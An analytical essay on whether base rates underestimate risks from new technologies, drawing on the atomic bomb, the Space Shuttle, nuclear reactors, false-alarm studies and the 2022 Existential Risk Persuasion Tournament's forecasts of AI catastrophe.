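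Frisch and Peierls considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. A bomb that used slow neutrons would have fizzled, because the heat would have pushed the uranium apart before much of it had split. Ord presents Perrin's 44 tons as an estimate for uranium-235 too, but Weart writes that in spring 1939 physicists pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium and had not seriously considered isolating much uranium-235. The two estimates may have differed so much partly because they were for different materials. If so, Perrin's figure could have been reasonable for a bomb made of natural uranium but a poor guide to whether anyone could build one from uranium-235.

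Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941. Ord compares its estimates with what the Americans later needed for Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

| | MAUD report, 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Material per bomb | 10 kg of uranium-235 | 64 kg of uranium, 80% of it uranium-235 |
| Explosive yield | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons of TNT |
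| Plant | $20 million for ten bombs a year | More than 40 times as much |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About 70 times as much |

The physical estimates were fairly good. The report implied a yield of 360 tons of TNT per kilogram of material, and Little Boy produced about 200. The bomb also contained more than twice as much uranium-235 as its design needed. The cost estimates were far worse, probably because nobody had ever separated uranium on an industrial scale. They were too low, which made a bomb look easier to build. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone had foreseen the final cost of two billion dollars.

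At first the report had little effect in the United States. The head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and told Lawrence about the results. The two men then pressed officials in Washington to act. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

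### What the formulas would have given

Suppose an assessor in 1933 wants to estimate the probability that someone will release usable atomic energy by the end of 1945. Someone did in December 1942, when Fermi's first reactor ran. At the time of her forecast, 37 years have passed since the discovery of radioactivity without such a release, and she is forecasting the next 12, so Laplace's rule gives 12/(37 + 12 + 1), or 24%. She could also have chosen the methods and records used in the other estimates.

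| Record in 1933 | Method | Chance by 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year since the discovery of the neutron | Laplace | 86% |
| 14 years since Rutherford first broke up nuclei | Laplace | 44% |
| 37 years since the discovery of radioactivity | Laplace | 24% |
| The same 37 years | Jeffreys prior | 13% |
| The same 37 years | First-trial probability of 1/300 | 3.4% |
| The same 37 years | Laplace, with half the initial weight on "never" | 0.6% |
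| 1,000 years of chemical explosives | Laplace | 1.2% |

The highest estimate is about 140 times the lowest. The 24% from Laplace's rule looks much better than Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", although Rutherford gave no number and limited his claim to known methods. So a forecaster who started from a base rate would not necessarily have been more sceptical than the experts.

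But the 24% came from the optimistic prior in Laplace's rule, not from any insight into physics. The rule takes no account of how promising an idea is. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. After 33 years without such lamps, the rule would have given them a 26% chance of arriving by 1945, slightly more than it gave usable atomic energy.

The thousand-year record of chemical explosives is a poor reference class for nuclear weapons because it included no trials of nuclear fission. Gunpowder and TNT get their energy from rearranging molecules, which releases a few electron volts at a time. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electron volts. Little Boy released about 200,000 times as much energy as TNT equal in weight to its uranium. No improvement in chemical explosives could have produced such a jump.

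The choice of starting date matters less with a first-trial probability of 1/300, which Davidson proposed for AGI. Counting from 1919 instead of 1896 raises the estimate only from 3.4% to 3.7%. Whether 1/300 was reasonable matters more. Until the 1930s, scientists studying the atom mainly wanted to understand it, and few were trying to produce atomic power. An assessor might have chosen a higher figure by comparing the field with ambitious engineering projects, or a much lower one by comparing it with alchemy.

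The formulas do worst when a forecaster updates them. If she always counts from 1896 and always estimates the chance of a nuclear weapon by 1945, her estimates fall steadily as 1945 approaches.

| Date | Main new evidence | Laplace | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Atoms contain enormous energy, but nobody can release it quickly | 62% | 8.9% |
| 1933 | Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | 24% | 3.4% |
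| 1939 | Uranium splits and releases neutrons | 12% | 1.7% |
| 1940 | A bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 1941 | The MAUD report describes a practical bomb | 8% | 1.1% |

Some decline is reasonable because fewer years remained. But each year also added another failure to the count, which did not reflect fission, the neutron measurements or the new critical mass. These discoveries convinced the physicists who knew about them that a bomb was feasible.

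An assessor who divided the problem into steps could have used that evidence to update her estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that in January 1939 she adopted Fermi's 10% for a chain reaction, and gave a 20% chance to obtaining enough suitable material if one was possible, and a 25% chance to finishing a bomb by 1945 if both succeeded. Multiplying the three gives 0.5%. Raising the first figure to 80% after the neutron measurements would bring the total to 4%. Raising the second to 60% after the Frisch–Peierls calculation would bring it to 12%, and raising the third to 60% after the American commitment would bring it to 29%. Her first estimate of 0.5% would still have been lower than almost every figure from a base rate, so dividing a problem into steps does not by itself prevent underestimation.

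### How much an expert's denial is worth

In his book *The Precipice*, Ord used Rutherford's and Fermi's remarks to argue that denials by eminent scientists are weak evidence. He accepted that such denials give us reason to doubt a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky used the same cases in an essay arguing that there will be no clear warning before AGI. He pointed out that most people learned that nuclear weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. In his reply, *Failures in technology forecasting*, the researcher Michael Aird agreed with much of this but thought the examples were less clear than the two writers implied.

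Aird points out that if Fermi meant a 10% chance of a chain reaction, he may have made no forecasting error, and only a larger set of his forecasts could show whether he was well calibrated. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that events to which Fermi gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time or half the time. The chain reaction should then move her to odds of five to one in favour of half the time, but only if she chose this forecast without knowing how it turned out. Aird suspects that people chose these cases because the experts had been wrong, which would make the cases almost useless for estimating how often experts err.

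A commenter on Aird's post replied that, to listeners, a badly worded forecast is hardly better than a wrong one. If experts say "remote" when they mean ten percent, the public cannot tell a serious danger from a negligible one. Rabi solved that problem by asking Fermi for a number. The commenter added that Fermi still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he built one. Even if his ten percent estimate was reasonable, the evidence needed to settle the question did not yet exist, so he could not have forecast the technology with any confidence.

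Rutherford probably believed what he said about the methods he knew, though Ord mentions in a footnote a suggestion that he was deliberately hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. He did once tell Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on the nucleus might someday matter for defence. But his private letter of 1922 was as sceptical as his speech, and in January 1936 he told a public audience that slow neutrons might be the way forward, which he would have been unlikely to do if he were trying to conceal the possibility.

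Ord thinks his conclusion holds even if Rutherford was hiding something, because the public statement was still unreliable. Aird answers that this argument would apply only where experts have a reason to mislead. That condition limits Ord's argument less than it seems to, since an expert on a dangerous technology may well have such a reason.

Aird also notes that Rutherford's remark provoked Szilard, which helped make Rutherford's prediction wrong. Aird therefore finds the failure less surprising than if the discovery had been about to happen anyway. A commenter drew the opposite lesson, because Rutherford could not have expected his dismissal to inspire the idea he was dismissing. If confident denials often had this effect, they would be even less reliable than Ord and Yudkowsky suppose. One case cannot show whether they do, and other physicists probably would have thought of a chain reaction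 soon after the discovery of fission, since Fermi, Oppenheimer and the Paris group all did so within about a week of one another.

Aird replies to Yudkowsky's point about Hiroshima that the secrecy of a wartime project was unusual, and that several governments had programmes of their own. Newspapers also discussed uranium bombs throughout 1939, and Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person that year could have known such weapons were conceivable. Most people could not have known how close they were. American physicists had largely stopped publishing their results on fission by mid-1940, so an outsider who relied on scientific journals in 1944 would have been using evidence about four years old. But Ord recounts that Soviet scientists noticed in 1940 that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals, and concluded that the United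 States must be working on a bomb.

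## Whether base rates underrate new technologies

Estimates from frequency formulas for an atomic bomb by 1945 fell during the very years when physicists were working out how to build one. People who distrust base rates see that failure as typical. Their general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Methods based on past frequency give a low probability to any kind of event that has no record.
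2. A new technology makes new kinds of event possible, including new kinds of catastrophe.
3. New technologies cause catastrophes more often than those low probabilities imply.
4. Estimates based on past frequency are therefore systematically too low for new technologies.

Here, forecasts are "systematically too low" if events happen more often than forecast across a set of technologies that someone chose before knowing how they would turn out. A single unlikely event isn't enough to show this.

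### Which methods give low figures

Plain frequency gives any unprecedented event a probability of zero, but Laplace's rule starts at one half. Suppose a forecaster had used the rule to estimate the chance that each of 1,000 major technologies in turn would end civilisation. Her forecasts would have been 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/1,001, which add up to about 6.5 expected catastrophes, but none happened. Without her first ten forecasts, the total is still about 4.5. Nobody could have checked her forecasts if civilisation had ended, but if Thomas is right, its survival is still evidence against them.

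Low estimates usually come from counting cases in which the new technology was absent, or from assigning some prior probability to the catastrophe never happening. The first premise is therefore an objection to the choice of reference class and prior.

The second premise is partly true. Some accidents, such as reactor accidents, were impossible before the technology existed. But most new machines contain a good deal of old technology, which can fail in the same ways it did before. The Space Shuttle was the first reusable spacecraft to carry a crew, but a solid-fuel rocket caused its first fatal accident, and engineers already had records of thousands of solid-fuel rocket flights.

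### Two catastrophes among a thousand technologies

The third premise is a claim about frequency, so testing it requires counting how often catastrophes happen. Suppose another forecaster considers 1,000 technologies before anyone uses them and gives each a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, which she defines as an accident that kills at least 100,000 people. Two of them do. Her forecasts were perfectly calibrated, because 0.2% of 1,000 is two, even though newspapers point out that she had called both disasters very unlikely.

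Someone who later writes a book about failed predictions will probably include those two technologies and leave out the other 998. Readers will see a forecaster who was wrong every time. An author who wanted to ridicule alarmists could instead collect only feared technologies that proved harmless. Neither book would provide evidence about calibration, because its author chose the cases by their outcomes.

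Even the full list of 1,000 would reveal only large errors. If the forecaster had given each technology a 0.02% chance of catastrophe, she would have expected 0.2 catastrophes in total, and the chance of two or more would have been under 2%. Her critics could reasonably say she had been too optimistic. If she had given each a 0.1% chance, the chance of two or more would have been 26%, so the same two catastrophes would hardly count against her.

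A government needs a forecaster to identify the most dangerous technologies as well as to be calibrated. Suppose that engineers could have recognised 20 of the technologies as unusually dangerous, and that both catastrophes came from those 20. A forecaster who gave each of them 10%, and the other 980 almost nothing, would also have been calibrated, but she would have been far more useful because the government would have known where to spend its safety budget. The flat figure of 0.2% was right on average but fifty times too low for the dangerous technologies. Critics of base rates have a stronger case when they make this complaint, but it is an objection to failing to use available evidence, not to frequencies in general.

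### Probabilities that have to add up

Raising every low estimate to a minimum such as 1% can overstate the total risk when the list of imaginable dangers is long. If someone lists 300 ways for a technology to end civilisation this century and gives each a 1% chance, the chances add up to 300%, but the total can't exceed 100% because civilisation can end only once. If the dangers are smaller, so that several could happen independently, the same estimates imply an average of three this century and only a 5% chance of none.

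A forecaster who wants to give one danger more probability must therefore take some from the others or defend a higher total. The total is often easier to check. Someone who used the same minimum probability for 300 feared disasters in each of the last three centuries would have expected nine disasters, and could compare that number with how many happened. To do this, she would have to list the fears people had at the time, including those that later generations forgot.

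### Hazards that grow with power

The argument against base rates would succeed if technologies became more dangerous as they became more powerful. Suppose that two of 1,000 technologies have caused catastrophes, and that the risk from each new technology has doubled with every 200 inventions. To produce two catastrophes on average, the risk must have risen from about 0.03% for each of the first 200 technologies to 0.5% for each of the last 200, and it will be about 1% for each of the next 200. We should expect about two catastrophes among those next 200, whereas the overall base rate of 0.2% implies only 0.4. A forecaster who used the base rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of five, and would keep underestimating it for as long as the risk kept doubling.

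It is reasonable to expect some growth of this kind, because a more powerful technology can do more damage when it fails or someone misuses it. A nuclear bomb, for example, releases far more energy than any chemical explosive of the same weight. But risk can also fall as power grows. Modern airliners carry more people at higher speeds than those of the 1930s, yet crash much less often per flight.

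Two catastrophes are too few to show which pattern holds. Even if the risk were constant, both would come from the last 500 of the 1,000 technologies a quarter of the time, so that result would be only weak evidence of a rising trend. Anyone who claims that the risk is growing therefore has to rely mainly on what is known about the technologies themselves.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Laplace's rule would have given a 1/26 chance (3.8%) of losing the 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman recorded estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight, which ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among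 managers. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The Shuttles flew 135 times, and NASA lost a second crew with *Columbia* in 2003. After the first 24 flights, two of the remaining 111 (1.8%) ended in the loss of the crew.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Compared with 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
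| Managers' judgement, according to Feynman | 0.001% | 1,800 times too low |
| Engineers' judgement | 1% | About half |
| Laplace's rule after 24 clean flights | 3.8% | About twice |
| Earlier solid-fuel rockets (booster failure only) | 2% to 8% | Slightly to several times higher |

The last row comes from a safety officer's count of previous rocket flights, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. He doubled these rates because each Shuttle had two boosters. A booster caused only one of the two Shuttle losses, so the record of older rockets probably overstated the danger from boosters.

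NASA may have had another figure besides the managers'. The Harvard Crimson's *Mass Rep Demands Explanation on Booster* describes a 1983 Air Force report that put the booster failure rate at 1 in 35 launches, about ten times the rate NASA officially used. This implies an official figure of around 1 in 350, which is much closer to the later record than the managers' figure. According to the Air Force report, more optimistic estimates had "no quantitative justification at all".

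Whichever figure NASA used, it did not base its optimism on past failure rates. Officials dismissed the record of earlier rockets because those had carried no crew, and argued that a manned vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The Shuttle's own record could not have justified their confidence either. The chance of 24 clean flights was 79% if the true risk was the engineers' 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was the managers' 1 in 100,000. The clean record was therefore only weak evidence for the managers' figure over the engineers'. By the rule of three, the managers would have needed about 300,000 clean flights to support their figure.

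Past success did mislead NASA in another way. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to stop hot gas leaking through the joints of the boosters. The gas had eroded them on several flights, and reviewers approved later flights partly because the earlier ones had returned safely. On one flight the gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The engineers designed the beam not to crack at all, so the crack is a sign that they misunderstood something.

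In a simple count of losses, a flight with damaged seals is a full success. An analyst could have learned more by estimating how often flights damaged a seal and how often that damage led to disaster, then multiplying the two. If, say, a quarter of flights damaged a seal and one in ten of those ended in disaster, the risk from the seals alone would be 2.5% per flight. She would have needed engineering tests to estimate the second rate, since no damaged seal had yet destroyed a Shuttle.

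In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) retells how Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, a NASA contractor, tried to stop the launch because temperatures below freezing were forecast and they thought the cold would make the seals too dangerous. Their managers first recommended a delay, then gave way when NASA officials objected. Laplace's 3.8% didn't take temperature into account, so on that day the engineers' reasoning deserved more weight than any average over past flights.

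The weight such warnings deserve in general is harder to judge. Investigators search the files after a disaster and often find a memo that predicted it. To judge how reliable such a memo was as a warning, they would also need to count similar memos about flights that went well.

The Shuttle's risk probably fell during its early years. In an analysis of the Shuttle's flight software, Orr (2015) cites a NASA study, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, which later put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. If the risk had stayed that high, the chance of 24 clean flights would have been only about 12%. Feynman found a similar improvement in the main engines. They had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 came in the first half. An early base rate can therefore be too high for later use of a machine that engineers keep repairing.

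### Nuclear reactors

The best-known early study of reactor accidents was the Rasmussen report, which the American government published in 1975. It estimated that a large reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Four years later, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Large American power reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one such accident. Under the Rasmussen estimate, the expected number was 0.25 and the chance of at least one was 22%. Worldwide, reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and three accidents have destroyed cores at large power stations: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Fukushima counts as one accident because a single tsunami led to the melting of three cores. Under the estimate, the expected number worldwide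 was one and the chance of three or more was about 8%. The estimate was therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three or four, although the study covered only American designs.

The Rasmussen group worked out how pumps, valves and power supplies could fail together, then multiplied the probabilities instead of relying on a base rate. A forecaster using Laplace's rule in 1975 would have had roughly 200 American reactor-years without a melted core, and would have estimated the risk at 1 in 202 per reactor-year. That implies about 25 melted cores in 5,000 reactor-years. She would have overestimated the risk by more than the engineers underestimated it.

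Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, quote a wider range from the Rasmussen report for accidents like Three Mile Island, from 1 in 250 to 1 in 25,000 reactor-years. The record fits easily inside that range. They add that these figures left out human error, among other things. At Three Mile Island, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Analysts who calculate a risk from its parts tend to underestimate it if they leave out a way for the system to fail. A base rate avoids this problem because it counts accidents whatever their cause.

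### Counting false alarms

Hansen and Tickner mainly studied the opposite mistake, in which regulators act against a danger that does not exist. Their review is a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was not real.

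| Their verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

They concluded that false alarms are few compared with neglected warnings, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precautions. If so, dismissing warnings about new technologies would usually be a worse choice than heeding them.

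The count of four false alarms depends heavily on the definitions. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first presented the findings in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". For example, he said they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and unproven statistical associations as cause and effect. He thought even a non-existent risk could count as real under such criteria, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

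Acid rain illustrates this objection. Hansen and Tickner counted it as a real risk, although someone who had predicted widespread damage to forests would have been largely wrong. An official American assessment in 1996 found that acid rain had harmed some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, but that most forests were not known to be affected. It is also very hard to prove that something is harmless. At the time of Hansen and Tickner's review, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing it.

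The four false alarms also exclude 11 cases in which regulators never acted. One is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Several large studies found no link, but the scare is not counted as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but someone who wants to know how often warnings are true should count it as false. If all 11 warnings were false, there were 28 true warnings and 15 false ones, leaving out the unclear and mixed cases. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

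Their sample is also a poor test of forecasts. It consists of warnings that critics had attacked, so it leaves out warnings that everyone agrees were right. The first volume of *Late Lessons*, from 2001, had the reverse problem because all its case studies covered warnings that people had ignored.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample. He took 31 health warnings, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a list of public controversies about technology that Edward Lawless published in 1977, before later research had settled many of them. Mazur then judged the warnings with decades of further evidence. A review of his book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports that 18 of the 31 (58%) were valid. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often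 than those from government agents or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference.

Mazur's result supports part of the case against base rates. If only a few technologies in a hundred seriously threaten health, but more than half of those that attract a public warning do, a forecaster who ignores the warning will greatly underestimate the risk. She should instead use the record of similar warnings, which is still a base rate. But a valid warning in Mazur's sample meant a real threat to health, so the 58% figure does not apply to warnings about the end of civilisation.

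Base rates can cause false alarms as well. One of Hansen and Tickner's four cases is the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. After a new strain infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey, officials noted that major epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and that no new strain had ever appeared without one. If we treat those as three strains and three epidemics, Laplace's rule gives a 4/5 chance that the new strain would cause an epidemic. The government vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, but the epidemic never came.

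### The recombinant DNA scare

The fear of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, is not on the list of 88. In 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for resistance to antibiotics, might escape and infect people. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence grew that standard laboratory bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory.

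Biologists have since done an enormous number of such experiments, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the dangers that Berg's group described. Someone who relied on the clean record of earlier laboratory genetics would have made a better forecast than someone who expected disaster. However, Berg's group had asked for a short delay because they could not rule out a disaster. They had not said that one was likely, and a 1% chance might have justified the delay. The safety record since then also reflects precautions such as the use of weakened bacteria, though the relaxed rules suggest that these were not the whole explanation.

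### Learning from a few trials

People often form a base rate from their own experience, without a formula. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev studied this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Some participants read a description of two gambles. Others learned about them by pressing two buttons on a screen, as often as they liked, and seeing what each one paid. Everyone then chose between the gambles.

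In one problem, participants could either lose 3 points for certain or take a one in ten chance of losing 32 points. About 64% of those who had read the odds chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned them by sampling. The second group acted as though the rare loss was less likely than it was.

One reason is that small samples often miss rare events. The typical participant pressed the buttons about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. If she never sees it and takes the observed frequency as her estimate, she will think the button is safe. With Laplace's rule, she would estimate the risk at 1/9, or 11%, which is close to the true 10%.

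This kind of learning may help to explain why a run of safe flights reassures people too much. If each launch has a 1% risk of loss, an engineer who watches 24 launches will probably see no losses. But most people know a technology that does not exist yet only from descriptions, and people who read about a rare event often give it too much weight. The experiment therefore gives us reason to expect people to worry too little about machines already in use, and possibly too much about those not yet built.

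### When the stakes lower the bar

Precautions can be justified even when the estimated risk is low. Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This follows from comparing expected costs, since a precaution is worth taking on average when the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss.

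Price supports the principle with examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. The economist Talbot Page made a similar argument in 1978. According to the National Academies, he held that regulators may need only a reasonable doubt about safety to act if the potential harm is many times greater than the potential benefit.

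Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings about existential risk from AI as "fearmongering". He argued that the journal needed a much stronger case to dismiss the warnings than the scientists needed to raise them. As a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI, he suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation, which he put at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By his own figures, that still amounts to about three serious accidents a year. The rate is also per flight, and it is unclear what would count as a flight for AI, so the limit has no definite meaning until someone defines an equivalent.

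The principle also seems to let anyone block a new technology by claiming a large enough disaster. Suppose a stranger claims that a new kind of kettle will kill 10^20 future people, and we give the claim a 1 in 10^15 chance of being true. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, so comparing expected losses favours banning the kettle. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts that it is a reasonable objection and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He adds that it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

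His answer makes the argument depend on the probability again. Someone who starts from a base rate may think that the chance of an AI disaster is tiny, and the size of the disaster gives her no reason to change that estimate. Beard and colleagues open their review with a remark by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wanted apocalyptic predictions to meet "higher standards of evidence" than other claims because the stakes are so great. Sagan and Price can both be right, because someone can doubt that a disaster will happen and still take precautions against it. Sagan was talking about which predictions to take seriously, whereas Price is mainly concerned with when to take precautions.

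Price's principle favours precaution most clearly when precautions have few drawbacks. The National Academies point out that a cautious policy may protect people less if it uses up resources they need elsewhere or creates new risks. Nitrites in cured meat can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner describe how American regulators decided in the 1970s to keep nitrites legal but require producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which stops most of the harmful substances from forming. These requirements were worth imposing whether the risk of cancer was large or small. A ban would have been worthwhile only if the cancers it prevented outweighed the extra deaths from botulism, and judging that would have required a much better estimate of the risk.

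## How base rates have been used in forecasts about advanced AI

People who have tried to make better estimates of the risk from advanced AI have often disagreed about which base rates to start from. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the largest such effort, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who think governments should ignore such estimates, called it the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind.

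### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Most of the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how the forecasting exercise worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Finally, they showed the merged teams what other teams had forecast and why. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion.

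The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Outcomes in 2100 would come too late to award prizes for accuracy, so for later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast. They also paid for well-argued written explanations.

Most of the median forecasts below come from a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The others come from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000.

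| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes or other natural causes lead to extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The medians don't show how widely members of each group disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

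### Base rates in the forecasters' arguments

The experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly about natural extinction. Karger points out that a base rate is easiest to find for this risk, since scientists have evidence about asteroid impacts going back millions of years. A 0.004% chance by 2100 is about one in two million per year, which is consistent with the upper limit of one in 870,000 per year that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the survival of the genus *Homo*. The agreement also shows that the experts were not more pessimistic than the superforecasters about everything.

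Natural plagues also have a historical base rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* puts it at about 25% per century, which implies about 20% by 2100, and adds that medicine is better now than in most of those centuries. For a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the superforecasters' median forecast was 3.62% and the experts' was 8.14%. If the historical plagues were on a similar scale, both groups adjusted well below the base rate.

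For AI, the estimate again depended on which years a forecaster counted. In 2022, Laplace's rule would have given a 0.04% chance of extinction by 2100 based on all the years of human existence, and a 50% chance based only on the years since 1945. Both medians lie between these figures, so the forecasters must have relied on other considerations.

In its written arguments, one team thought that killing nearly everyone would be so difficult that the probability was very low on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". The team didn't say in that passage which events it had counted, although the size of the base rate depends on that. Another team warned that when there is no base rate, people tend to underestimate how well society will defend itself. This could be true, but it is a claim about how often people have made that mistake, so it needs a record of past cases to support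 it.

Several teams used the history of AI forecasts as a reference class, noting that enthusiasts had repeatedly predicted human-level AI too early. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Other participants noted that AI had more recently often advanced faster than experts predicted. One team mentioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI tests but overestimated it on the one most closely related to safety.

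Predictions about AI had tended to be too optimistic over the previous 75 years, but in the last few years AI had improved faster than forecasters expected, so the base rate depended on how far back a forecaster looked. Neither record includes any cases of what happens after AGI arrives.

Other arguments did not depend on past frequencies. Some teams pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes, so to cause extinction an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. This is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and both groups did give extinction a much lower probability. But it is little help in estimating how likely the smaller catastrophe is.

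### Did the forecasters work from the parts?

A later survey suggests that some superforecasters chose a low overall figure without first estimating the probabilities behind it. The 78 who replied gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they were asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. A forecaster who gave both median answers could consistently put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%, because the overall risk must be at least that chance multiplied by 1%.

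Yet the superforecasters' median date for the arrival of an advanced AI system was 2060. If they gave AGI by 2070 even a 50% chance, their estimate of the overall risk should have been at least 0.5%, more than twice what they said. This gap shows why it helps to ask about arrival and harm separately. It does not prove that any individual was inconsistent, because the two questions defined advanced AI differently and medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other.

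Forecasters may also have anchored on numbers that weren't base rates. A commenter on Hadshar's summary noticed that the background material on AI listed seven earlier risk estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had been reluctant to move far from that figure. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organisers changed how they asked the question. The experts might be less suggestible than the public, but a group's median isn't enough to tell how much the wording influenced it.

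Recruitment may also have affected the medians. According to the same commenter, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But Karger says three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working to reduce the dangers to spend dozens of hours forecasting them. We therefore can't assume that the true probability lies between the two medians.

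### Why discussion changed so little

Between the first and last stages of the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' final median was still about eight times as high. Karger thinks the change may have come from news about AI safety as much as from persuasion.

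Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when it will be decades before anyone can show they were wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which supports this explanation.

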